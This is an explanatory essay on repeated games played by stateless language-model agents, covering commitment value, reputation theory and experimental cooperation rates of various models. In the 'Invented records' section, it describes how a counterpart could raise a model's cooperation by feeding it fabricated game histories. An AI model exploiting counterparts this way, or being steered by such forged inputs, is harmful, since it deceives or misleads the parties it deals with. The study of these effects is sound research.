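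The participants were 100 students and 149 online workers, who played mostly short games, and another 101 students, who played longer ones. Only 1–3% of each group made the best choice every time. More than half cooperated at least once after setting off the punishment, and in the longer games about three-fifths did. This could only lose them points, since the computer never cooperated again.

Many others cooperated at first and then defected in what they seem to have guessed was the last round. In one 15-round game, a student cooperated for five rounds and then defected for ten. The student earned 765 points but would have earned 1,125 by cooperating throughout.

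These people had far more information than a stateless model has. They could see an error-free history and the computer's next move before they chose their own, and they had no reason to doubt the computer's commitment. When they cooperated after the punishment had begun, they were ignoring information they had. A stateless agent that pays in full for cheap parts, by contrast, may be making the best choice available to it.

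But a player who can see the history can also try to outguess the opponent, and the students in the longer games did this badly enough that 85.6% of them would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game. Always cooperating, which needs no memory, would have earned them 7,425 points. They averaged about 6,430, and the best strategy would have earned 7,650. Duffy and colleagues calculate that always cooperating would have earned 3,600 points in the shorter games, where δ was usually below one half, less than the average student's 3,835.

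## Games in which a fixed policy does well

In the parts deal, both sides can gain by cheating, and the supplier always cheats because a stateless buyer cannot respond. In other trades, only one side can gain by cheating. If that side is the stateless model, the counterpart can use its records to discourage cheating, but if only the counterpart can gain, the trade breaks down as it does in the parts deal.

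The product-choice game is a standard example. Suppose a firm sells a translation to a publisher every week. The firm either revises its draft carefully (high quality) or sends it unrevised (low quality). At the same time, the publisher orders either a custom translation in its house style or a standard one. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Custom order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
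| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller gets 1 more by delivering low quality, whatever the publisher orders. The publisher does better with a custom order if the quality is high and with a standard order if it is low. If they deal only once, the seller delivers low quality, the publisher orders standard, and each gets 1.

### A stateless seller

Suppose the firm sells through a stateless model, and the publisher orders custom translations until it receives a bad one, then only standard ones after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, always delivering high quality is worth 20 to the firm, and always delivering low quality is worth 3 + 9 = 12. High quality is at least as good whenever the discount factor is one half or more. No mix of the two is better than the better pure policy, and delivering high quality 90% of the time is worth only about 11.5.

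The publisher has no reason to cheat. Mailath (2007) points out in *Reputation Effects* that the buyer's order is already a best response to high quality, so the buyer needs no deterrent. The model never needs to punish anyone, so its lack of memory does not hurt the firm.

The publisher's threat is also credible if the publisher treats a bad translation as evidence about the model's policy. If one instance skips the revision, later instances will tend to skip it for the same reason, so the publisher should expect more low-quality translations, and its best response is a standard order.

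If the publisher already knows the model's policy, it doesn't need a threat. When the model delivers high quality 95% of the time, the publisher averages 2.85 from custom orders and 1.95 from standard ones, so it should order custom even in the week after a bad translation. In the parts deal, by contrast, a single mistake could end cooperation under the strict trigger.

### A stateless buyer

If the publisher orders through a stateless model while the translation firm keeps the records, the firm delivers low quality every week, for the same reason that the supplier ships cheap parts. The publisher's best policy is then to order standard translations, and each side gets 1.

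If a publisher's model always ordered custom, the firm would deliver low quality and the publisher would get 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, the firm would earn 30 by delivering low quality and 20 by delivering high quality. The firm would benefit from being able to commit to high quality, because it would then earn 2 a week instead of 1, but it would break a mere promise each time.

In both cases the record-keeper plays a static best response to the model's policy, so good trade can survive only if the record-keeper's action in it is a static best response to the model's action. A buyer who keeps the record meets this condition, because a custom order is a best response to high quality. A seller who keeps the record does not, because low quality is a better response to a custom order than high quality is.

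### Buyers who see the past but ignore the future

Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, study a seller who meets a new buyer in every round. Each buyer sees all past play but buys only once, so they don't care about later rounds and play a static best response. A record-keeper facing a stateless model also plays static best responses, but because it cannot influence what the model will do in later rounds, even though it cares about them. Unlike a stateless seller, the seller in the paper sees the history and chooses afresh each round.

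Fudenberg and colleagues note that the order of moves can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. If the short-lived player moves first, the long-lived one can respond within the same round. This also works in the parts deal if the supplier must ship before the buyer's instance decides on payment and the instance can inspect the parts. Under the policy "pay in full only for good parts", the supplier gets 3 for honesty and 1 for cheating, so honesty is its static best response. Because the supplier keeps records, the buyer has a reason not to withhold payment for good parts. The instance needs no memory because everything it must respond to happens in its own round.

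According to *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a sufficiently patient seller facing short-lived buyers in the product-choice game can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. The seller would earn more than 2 if it could sometimes deliver low quality while buyers kept ordering the custom product, but the argument of Fudenberg and colleagues shows why it can't.

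Suppose the seller's highest average payoff in any equilibrium were 2.4. Buyers order custom only if they expect high quality at least half the time, so the seller must be willing to deliver it in the first round. If it does, it gets at most 2 in that round and averages at most 2.4 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the overall average is at most

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.36,

which is less than the supposed 2.4. Applying the same step to 2.36 gives 2.324, and repeating it brings the limit down to 2. In general, the cap is what the seller earns from the least profitable action it has to be willing to take.

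A seller who sometimes delivers low quality must be indifferent between the two qualities, so buyers have to offset the extra 1 that low quality earns. With a discount factor of 0.9, they could do this with a public lottery after each bad delivery that switches them permanently to standard orders with probability 1/9. The switch lowers the value of the seller's future from 20 to 10, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 1/9 × 10 = 1. Eventually the lottery triggers the switch and good trade ends, even though the seller has only done what buyers expected.

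If buyers could inspect the seller's coin after each round, they could punish the seller for ignoring the coin without punishing low quality that the coin required. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient seller could then average up to 2.5. A seller who weighted all rounds equally could also reach 2.5, even if the coin stayed hidden.

Noisy evidence of quality makes matters worse for a seller who chooses each round. Suppose buyers see only reviews, which are good with probability p after high quality and r after low quality. Mailath gives the seller's highest equilibrium payoff as

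2 − (1 − p)/(p − r).

With p at 0.9 and r at 0.1, this is 1.875, because buyers must sometimes punish a seller for an undeserved bad review. With p at two thirds and r at one third, it is 1, so good trade disappears. A model known to deliver high quality every time would earn 2 in both cases, because buyers would already know what they were getting and would have no reason to change their orders after a bad review.

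### Commitment value

A player's commitment value is what it earns by fixing its policy first and letting the other side respond. Economists also call it the Stackelberg payoff.

If the translation model delivers high quality with probability q each week, a custom order averages 3q for the publisher and a standard one averages 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. The publisher therefore does better with custom orders when q is above one half. The seller averages 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from custom orders and 1 − q from standard ones, so it does best by keeping q as low as it can without losing the custom orders.

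| Chance of high quality | Publisher's best order | Seller's average | Publisher's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Custom | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Custom | 2.33 | 2 |
| 51% | Custom | 2.49 | 1.53 |
| 50% | Either | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 49% | Standard | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| 0% | Standard | 1 | 1 |

The commitment value is 2.5 if the publisher orders custom when indifferent. If it orders standard when indifferent, the seller can still get arbitrarily close to 2.5 by keeping q slightly above one half. Compared with always delivering high quality, a payoff of 2.5 gives the seller half a point more and leaves the publisher with 1.5 points less.

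Fudenberg and colleagues' seller can't reach 2.5 because it decides each week whether to follow its coin. When the coin lands on high quality, the seller would earn 1 more by ignoring it, so buyers have to punish low quality to keep the seller willing to provide high quality. With a fixed policy, the firm chooses the whole mixture at the start and no instance decides separately whether to follow it. Each action therefore doesn't have to be profitable by itself, and buyers don't need to punish weeks of low quality.

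The mixture has to be unpredictable. If the model used the date to alternate between high and low quality, a publisher that knew the schedule would order custom in the good weeks and standard in the bad ones, and the seller would average only 1.5. A schedule can work on less informed buyers. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) considers buyers who don't know the date and see only how often a seller shirked in its last K deliveries. If a seller shirks once every K rounds, such a buyer estimates the chance of low quality in the next delivery at about 1/K and may keep trusting the seller.

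A firm aiming for 51% shouldn't leave the randomising to a language model. Given what Yang and Zhang found, a model told to revise 51% of its drafts might revise nearly all of them, and one told to revise 49% might revise almost none. Small errors matter because the seller's payoff falls by about 2 as q drops below one half.

### Chicken

A fixed policy can gain even more in the game of Chicken. Two hauliers share a loading bay, and every morning each either insists on the early slot (dares) or gives way (yields). If both yield, they share the slot and get 3 each. If only one dares, that one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they block the entrance and get 0 each.

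Suppose one haulier books through a stateless model that is known to always dare. The other haulier gets 1 by yielding and 0 by daring, so it yields every morning and the model earns 4. If the model always yielded, the other haulier would dare and the model would earn 1. If the model dares with probability p, the other haulier gets 3 − 2p by yielding and 4 − 4p by daring, so it yields when p is at least one half, assuming it yields when the two payoffs are equal. The model then averages 3 + p, which is highest when it always dares.

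The other haulier can't change a stateless model's behaviour by daring for a week, though this could work against a player with a memory. The model will dare the following week just as it did before, and the haulier will have been 1 worse off each morning of the fight.

The commitment value is never lower than the security value, but in some games it is no higher:

| Game and the model's role | Security value | Commitment value |
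|---|---|---|
| Parts deal, either side | 1 | 1 |
| Product choice, as buyer | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 |
| Product choice, as seller | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 |

Fixing the policy helps when it changes the other side's best response in the model's favor. It can't do that in the parts deal, because the supplier's best response is to cheat no matter what the model does.

But a developer doesn't usually write a separate policy for every game. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies the strategic advantages of rules of thumb that bundle different games together when an opponent may observe the rules. A model that always insists on the early slot may also insist in disputes where the other side gains by fighting back, so the developer has to judge the rule by its results across all the games it covers.

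### How a simple machine can blackmail a clever opponent

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) consider a repeated game between a player who can use any strategy and one limited to connected finite automata, machines that can get from any of their states to any other. They show that the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine. But in some games the restricted player can exploit this to "blackmail" the unrestricted one.

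The stronger player can study the weaker player's machine for as long as it needs to and then play a best reply. If only the long-run average payoff counts, the time spent studying doesn't lower the stronger player's result. But a weaker player who expects this can choose the machine whose best reply gives the weaker player the highest payoff. In Chicken, that could be a one-state machine that always dares. The stronger player will work this out and yield, since its greater ability gives it no better option.

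Connectedness matters because testing a machine can change how it plays from then on. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that the condition excludes "vengeful" strategies, which may penalise a player for ever because of one early action. The trigger strategy is vengeful because an opponent who defects once to test it can never end the punishment. A stateless model has only one state and is therefore connected, so an opponent who keeps records can test it without setting off a permanent punishment.

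Machines with more states can be much harder to study. Fortnow and Whang describe one for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the other player enters a secret sequence of moves. With 21 states, the sequence can be 20 moves long, and finding it can take about a million rounds. A stateless model can't hide anything this way, so the other player can learn how it plays much sooner.

In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the stronger player has the advantage. Gilboa and Samet show that the stronger player can drive the weaker player's long-run payoff down to its security level, even if the weaker player may choose any finite automaton. Blackmail fails in these games because it relies on an outcome that both sides prefer to a fight, and a zero-sum game has none.

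Finite automata that don't toss coins as they play have a security level of −1 in matching pennies, because an opponent can predict their every move. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) lets players choose their machines at random before play begins. A player can then protect itself almost fully by picking a long random string of moves and repeating it, provided that its machine is large and the opponent's is not vastly larger. A one-state machine isn't enough, because it can only play always heads or always tails, and the first round reveals which. A stateless model that tosses a fair coin each round still averages 0.

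### Being unable to receive messages

A limitation of this kind can help a negotiator. In *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes people who bargain by post and can make binding final offers. An offer binds its writer once it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because no offer from the other side can deter them from making their own.

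*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum post about the book, gives the example of two people who parachute into unknown mountains and have to find each other. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive. That person can announce a position and wait there, so the other has to do all the walking. The post also quotes Schelling's observation that a business that collects debts through an agency is unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas or threats.

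The stateless haulier has a similar advantage. Its rival can't wear it down over several weeks, remind it of past fights or build a reputation for toughness with it. But the rival can still send the model messages in the current round. If it wrote "We are sending our lorry whatever you do", an instance that believed this would do better to yield. Staff also used messages to talk Anthropic's shopkeeper into discounts. To get the full advantage, the model must also ignore threats and pleas that arrive with the day's booking, or the haulier must keep them out of the prompt.

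The rival must also know that the messages will have no effect. Schelling stresses that others must *know* that the person can't receive letters. A rival that believes the model remembers last week's fight may keep fighting to influence it, in which case both sides lose.

### If the counterpart doesn't know the policy

A policy has its commitment value only after the counterpart has learned it, or at least expects it. The counterpart need not be confident at first. Suppose the publisher thinks there is a 1% chance that the translation model always delivers high quality. Each time the model delivers high quality that the publisher thought at most 50% likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles this belief. After six such surprises, the belief is at least 64%, and the publisher orders custom from then on. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the general limit on the number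 of such surprises as ln μ / ln π, where μ is the starting belief and π is the level of confidence the counterpart needs.

Mixtures take longer to learn. Mailath and Samuelson measure how far a forecast is from the truth by relative entropy. For a model that delivers high quality with probability q and a publisher who expects 50–50, this is

d = q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q)).

The publisher's expected forecasting errors total at most ln(1/μ) over all rounds. It orders standard only in rounds where its error is at least d, so the expected number of such rounds is at most ln(1/μ)/d. With μ at 1%, this limit is about 7 rounds for a model that always delivers high quality, 81 for one that does so two thirds of the time, and 23,000 for one that does so 51% of the time. The publisher may learn much faster than these limits imply.

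The best fixed policy therefore depends on how patient the firm is. With μ at 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, Mailath and Samuelson's bound guarantees an average payoff of about 1.87 to a model that always delivers high quality, but only 0.71 to one that delivers it two thirds of the time. With a discount factor of 0.999, the guarantees are 1.99 and 2.17.

Learning can also fail to start. In a variant that Mailath and Samuelson call the purchase game, customers see the quality only if they buy. They gain 1 from high quality, lose 1 from low quality and get 0 if they don't buy. A one-time customer won't buy if it thinks the chance of high quality is below 50%, and if all of them think so, nobody ever learns the quality. A record-keeper has more reason to try. Suppose it knows that the model always delivers the same quality. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trial purchase loses 1 if the quality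 is low and starts a series of purchases worth 10 in total if it is high. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of high quality is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

In Pei's model, a patient seller can secure about as much as it would by committing to high quality, even if buyers see only the last delivery. The result assumes that buyers think the seller might be one who always delivers high quality, and that high quality costs the seller strictly less when buyers trust it. In the translation example, high quality costs 1 whether or not buyers trust the seller, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

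A counterpart that expects the right action may still not play its best response if it fears that doing so will trigger punishment. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which the first player always chooses the same action, and the best reply gives both players 10. But the second player thinks there is a 10% chance of facing an "enforcer", who will turn hostile unless the second player gives a different reply every other round. That reply gives the second player 9 and the first player, say, −5. The second player averages 9.5 by complying and at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 by refusing. It therefore complies, and the first player averages 2.5 instead of 10.

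An enforcer needs a memory, so a second player that knew the model was stateless could rule out that it was an enforcer and make the best reply every time. A stateless model may therefore do better with a fixed policy if it lets the second player know that it has no memory. This matters less in Chicken, because a rival that yields to a model that always dares already gets its security value of 1, and no later punishment could hold it below that.

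### When two fixed policies meet

If both hauliers use stateless models that always dare, both get 0 every morning, and neither model can detect the repeated failure. Schelling's letter writers have the same problem when their final offers cross in the post and commit them to incompatible prices. A commenter on the forum post points out that if both parachutists know the trick, deciding whether to break the radio is itself a game of Chicken.

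A haulier that has to choose a policy before it knows its rival should allow for the chance that the rival won't adapt to that policy. Suppose the rival adapts with probability r and otherwise always dares. Always daring then averages 4r, and always yielding gets 1 in either case. Daring half the time averages 3.5 against a rival that adapts and yields when indifferent, and 0.5 against one that always dares, which makes 0.5 + 3r overall. Always daring is best if r is above one half, daring half the time is best if r is between one sixth and one half, and always yielding is best if r is below one sixth.

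The problem is harder to avoid if both hauliers use the same model with the same prompt. Their instances follow one policy, so one cannot always dare while the other always yields. They can both yield and get 3 each, or use an outside signal, such as the date or a booking number, to take turns.

### Revising the policy between versions

A stateless model's policy can still change, because developers replace their models and firms rewrite their prompts. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet commits him only if the seller can't negotiate with the third party, who might cancel it for a modest sum. The developer of a stateless model is in the third party's position. An instance can't respond to pressure that builds up over several weeks, but the developer can read the logs and change the next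 version.

A rival haulier may therefore fight to influence the developer. With weekly payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9 per week, yielding for ever is worth 10 to the rival. If it dares instead, it gets 0 until the developer gives in and makes the model always yield, and 4 a week after that. Daring is worth 40 × 0.9ⁿ if the developer gives in after n weeks, so the rival should be willing to fight for up to 13 weeks. If the developer reviews the policy only once, after four weeks, fighting is worthwhile when the chance of a concession is above about 17%.

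If the developer uses the same policy for many customers, it has a reason to keep daring even when one rival fights. Changing to always yielding would lose 3 a week for every rival that now yields. The developer could avoid this by making an exception for the rival that fights, but other rivals would then have a reason to fight for exceptions too.

The developer may also want to change the policy for its own benefit. Once the publisher trusts the translation model, the developer could release a version that always delivers low quality. The developer would earn 3 instead of 2 in the first week, but if the publisher then ordered standard until the next version, the developer would earn 1 instead of 2 in every later week. With a discount factor of 0.9, the change loses money if the version lasts at least three weeks. Frequent updates therefore make a promise of high quality harder to believe.

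A mixed policy is easier to change unnoticed. If the firm lowered the chance of high quality from 51% to 30%, it would average 2.7 while the custom orders continued. After ten weeks the publisher would typically have received three good translations, but the old policy would produce three or fewer about 16% of the time. A firm that can change the mixture at will is in nearly the same position as the seller in Fudenberg and colleagues, whose buyers can't check how it randomizes. To make its commitment to the 51% mixture credible and earn the 2.5, the firm could let a third party draw the random numbers and publish them after each delivery.

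## What language models do when the history is hidden

In the translation and loading-bay examples, a firm chose its model's policy to suit the game. A firm that only writes a prompt gets whatever policy the weights and the prompt produce. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how that policy changes with the history length, the number of past rounds shown to the model.

The experiments used seven models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 12B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Two or three instances of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 past rounds. The prompt gave a 99% probability that another round would follow and instructed the models to maximise their total payoff in the long run. In the main experiment,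 the models also had to write out their reasoning before choosing.

The models played four games, including the three described here. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected, while a lone defector got 300. In the public goods game, three players each had one point to keep or put into a pool, and each player received half a point for every point in the pool. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points, and claiming 5 counted as cooperating. Both received the lower claim, but if the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 more points and the higher claimant lost 2.

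The fourth was a trust game in which both players moved at once. As in the translation deal, only one role gains by defecting against a cooperator. A player in that role gets 20 instead of 10 by defecting, while a player in the other role gets 6 instead of 10.

### No history, one round or two

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in two of the games, by history length.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 80 rounds | Trust game: 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
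|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4 | 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 45.0 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 14.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.2 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

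With no history, cooperation ranged from 2.7% to 81.7% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.2% to 14.5% in the trust game. When the models could see one round, they all cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Results varied more in the trust game, where Llama 3.3 and Qwen went from almost no cooperation to 100%, but Gemma stayed at 0.1% until it could see two rounds. In all 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was higher with two rounds of history than with none.

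Theory gives a reason to expect such a jump, since two players who see nothing cannot punish each other, while one round of history is enough to play tit-for-tat. But Liu and colleagues gave both players the same history in these runs, so adding a round let the model see its partner's past moves and also let the partner see the model's. In the parts deal, the supplier has records all along, so the manufacturer would want to know the effect of changing only what the model can see.

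The study does not test a player with no history against one with full records. If models without history cooperated in such a match as often as they did in the study's prisoner's dilemma, the player with records would do best by always defecting. It would average about 263 points a round against Mistral and about 105 against Gemma, compared with 200 from mutual cooperation.

### Long histories

Cooperation fell as histories grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations, which is the "memory curse" of the title. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated in 92% of its choices when it could see two rounds, 36% with five and 21% with eighty. The 18 also include much smaller declines, such as Mistral's drop from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game. Cooperation was lower with 80 rounds of history than with none in only five combinations.

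Liu and colleagues think old defections are to blame. When the prompt shows the last 80 rounds, a single defection stays in it for the next 80 rounds, along with any retaliation that followed. They counted words in about 378,000 pieces of the models' reasoning and found that cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer with longer histories, while defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" stayed about as common.

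They then trained Mistral on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the future, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose to at least 95.9% in all four games, even in the traveler's dilemma, where it had been 16.6%. They selected the examples by style of reasoning and not by action, but 98% of those that passed the filter ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore simply have learned to cooperate.

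Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds in view, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 6.9% of its trust game choices when it reasoned first and in all of them when it answered immediately. Liu and colleagues highlight, for each model, the game where reasoning did the most damage. Reasoning helped in some other games. For example, with 80 rounds in view, Gemma contributed to the public pool 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

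An experiment with people suggested that a short memory can be better for cooperation than a longer one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, had 368 students play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Pairing was random and anonymous, so each student met each of the other seven about 21 times without recognising them. The screen showed what the two players had done in their last one, two, three or four meetings, or showed no history.

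Students cooperated in about half of their choices at the start. Among those who saw no history, the rate fell to about 10%. In the other conditions it dipped and then rose above 50%. Over the second half of the session, students who could see two rounds cooperated most, at about 60%, which was significantly more than those who could see four. Students with longer histories were slower to resume cooperation after a run of defections.

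The students without a history still remembered the session, so over many rounds they could learn that strangers in their group mostly defected. A stateless model can't learn this, so its cooperation rate wouldn't fall in the same way.

### Unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also paired a player who could see two rounds with one who could see eighty. In the trust game, the player with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated in 4.2% of rounds and its partner in 32.3%. The partner kept trying to cooperate because it could see each defection for only two rounds. All five pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both players could see two rounds.

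Liu and colleagues call the long-memory players "grudge-holders", but a player who defects against a partner that keeps returning to cooperation might equally be exploiting it, and cooperation rates don't show which explanation is right. In their trust game results, player 1 always has the short memory. The two roles have different payoffs, so the role may explain part of the gap.

The public goods game doesn't have this problem, because all three players have the same payoffs. In groups with one short-memory player and two long-memory players, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 37.7% of the time when it had the short memory and 5.0% when it had a long one. Mistral's figures were 70.6% and 48.8%. The two Llama models showed almost no gap. Adding players with long memories didn't always reduce cooperation. Mixed groups of Llama 4 Scout cooperated about 90% of the time, compared with 83% when everyone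 could see two rounds.

These matches resemble one-sided monitoring more than any others in the study, but the resemblance is weak because a player who can see two rounds can still punish its opponent.

### Invented records

To test whether the length of the prompt or the content of the history caused the decline in cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, cooperation in the trust game rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama 3.3, from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama 4 Scout and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma. GPT-OSS 20B reached only 36.3%, and Mistral 45.4%. The number of rounds in the prompt had not changed, so their content must have caused the difference.

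All five models cooperated more when shown 78 invented rounds and two real ones than when shown only the two real rounds. A counterpart whose own software sends the calls to the model could therefore get more cooperation by faking the history than by deleting it, but it would have to replace most of the record. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, cooperation from Gemma and Llama 4 Scout was back below 12%.

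GPT-OSS 20B also cooperated much less when the invented rounds were not all friendly. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues tried a record that mixed rounds of full cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, in proportions based on actual play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely friendly record and 3.1% after the mixed one. Both Llama models cooperated almost all the time with either record.

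### When the language model keeps the records

In the experiment by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, a model had to guess its opponent's strategy. This is closer to one-sided monitoring, but with the roles reversed, since the model could see recent rounds and some of its opponents followed rules that ignored the past. The payoffs were the same as in the parts deal. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's average probability of defecting was 60% in the first ten rounds, 92% in the next ten and 98% in the last ten. By then it had identified the opponent's rule with near certainty.

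Defecting is the best reply to a stateless cooperator, and a language model found this reply within 30 rounds. But the model also grew more likely to defect against tit-for-tat, from 55% to 73%, even though defecting lowered its score there. Some of the increase in defection against the cooperator may therefore come from a general drift towards defection.

A model that is told its opponent's policy can exploit it at once. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points.

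Other experiments have hidden the history from language models without giving it to a well-informed opponent. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) compares a "Reflex" agent with no memory system to agents that keep a record, and concludes that selective recall is crucial for consistent long-run strategies. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personality types played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hiding the history from all of them made little difference, and they still cooperated 49.3% of the time.

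### Models that could see the history

In most research on language models in repeated games, the models can see the history. Akata and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in games of ten rounds. When an opponent defected in the first round and then cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, a response that depended on seeing the history. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

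Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, again with the payoffs of the parts deal. Their more advanced models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One tournament also included Claude 3 Haiku. The models had access to up to 20 past moves and to the chance that a match would end after each round.

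| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

A 75% chance of ending after each round corresponds to a discount factor of one quarter, well below the one half that the trigger strategy needs to sustain cooperation. Gemini's switch to defection is consistent with this, but GPT-4o mini moved toward cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and let strategies multiply or die out between phases according to their scores. In this tournament GPT-4o mini died out, although it had scored almost as much per move as Gemini (2.17 against 2.21).

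Newer models differ even more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in ten-round games where the models could see the full history. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

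According to Affonso, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If the history were hidden, the model would have to treat both cases alike. Its play in the first round, when there is no history yet, is only a hint of what it might do, because it would see the later rounds and could retaliate in them. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99–100% of the time in the first round. At that rate, a supplier who always cheated would average almost 5 a week in the parts deal.

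Policies also changed from one version to the next. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, so a manufacturer that replaced one with the other could end up with a buyer that behaves very differently under the same instructions.

### Competence and recognising the test

Games like these may measure how well a model reads a payoff table, or whether it recognises a textbook example, more than how it would treat a real supplier.

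Some of the weaker models clearly misread the payoffs. When shown no history, Gemma explained a defection in the trust game partly by saying that cooperation "guarantees a modest payoff" of 10 points. A cooperator gets 10 only if the other player also cooperates, and otherwise gets 2 or nothing, depending on the role. Gemma's 1.4% cooperation rate in that game may therefore be due as much to a mistake as to caution. The mistake would still matter to a firm using the model, because every instance could repeat it, but it is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do.

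Recognition of the game is harder to rule out. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised knowledge helped little in their tournaments, because the models faced random players, uncertain endings and other language models. But their prompt used the standard payoffs, and "defect when the game is about to end" is a textbook lesson. Tirapongprasert and colleagues never named the game in their prompt, but when they translated activity in the model's inner layers into words, they kept finding terms such as "strategy" and the Chinese for "some players". They think the model recognised an economic game.

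If a model plays a part because it recognises the game, rewording the prompt might change its behaviour. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story, but GPT-4 stayed unforgiving. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks to be routine. Its case study keeps the game the same and varies the prompt's persona, instructions and presentation of the history. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar design with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Affonso planned tests with cover stories and different goals but did not run them at scale.

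A firm could avoid much of this problem by testing its own model's policy with the real prompt and realistic offers. The published rates are a poor substitute because none comes from an agent that was buying parts.

### Disposition or calculation

A model that cannot see the history might cooperate because training has made cooperation its default, or because it has reasoned that cooperating leads to a better outcome. The difference matters to the manufacturer because a model that relies on such reasoning might stop cooperating when the prompt describes the supplier differently.

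The prompt that Liu and colleagues used allows for both explanations. They told the models that the other player would see their current action in future rounds. This was false when the history length was zero, because the other player saw no history either. But a model that accepted the statement would assume it was in much the same position as the stateless buyer, facing a record-keeper. If the record-keeper was committed to the trigger strategy, always cooperating would be worth 200/0.01 = 20,000 points, and always defecting 300 + 9,900 = 10,200. If the record-keeper was free to cheat, the model should defect. A model that calculated correctly could therefore cooperate or defect, depending on which kind of record-keeper it expected.

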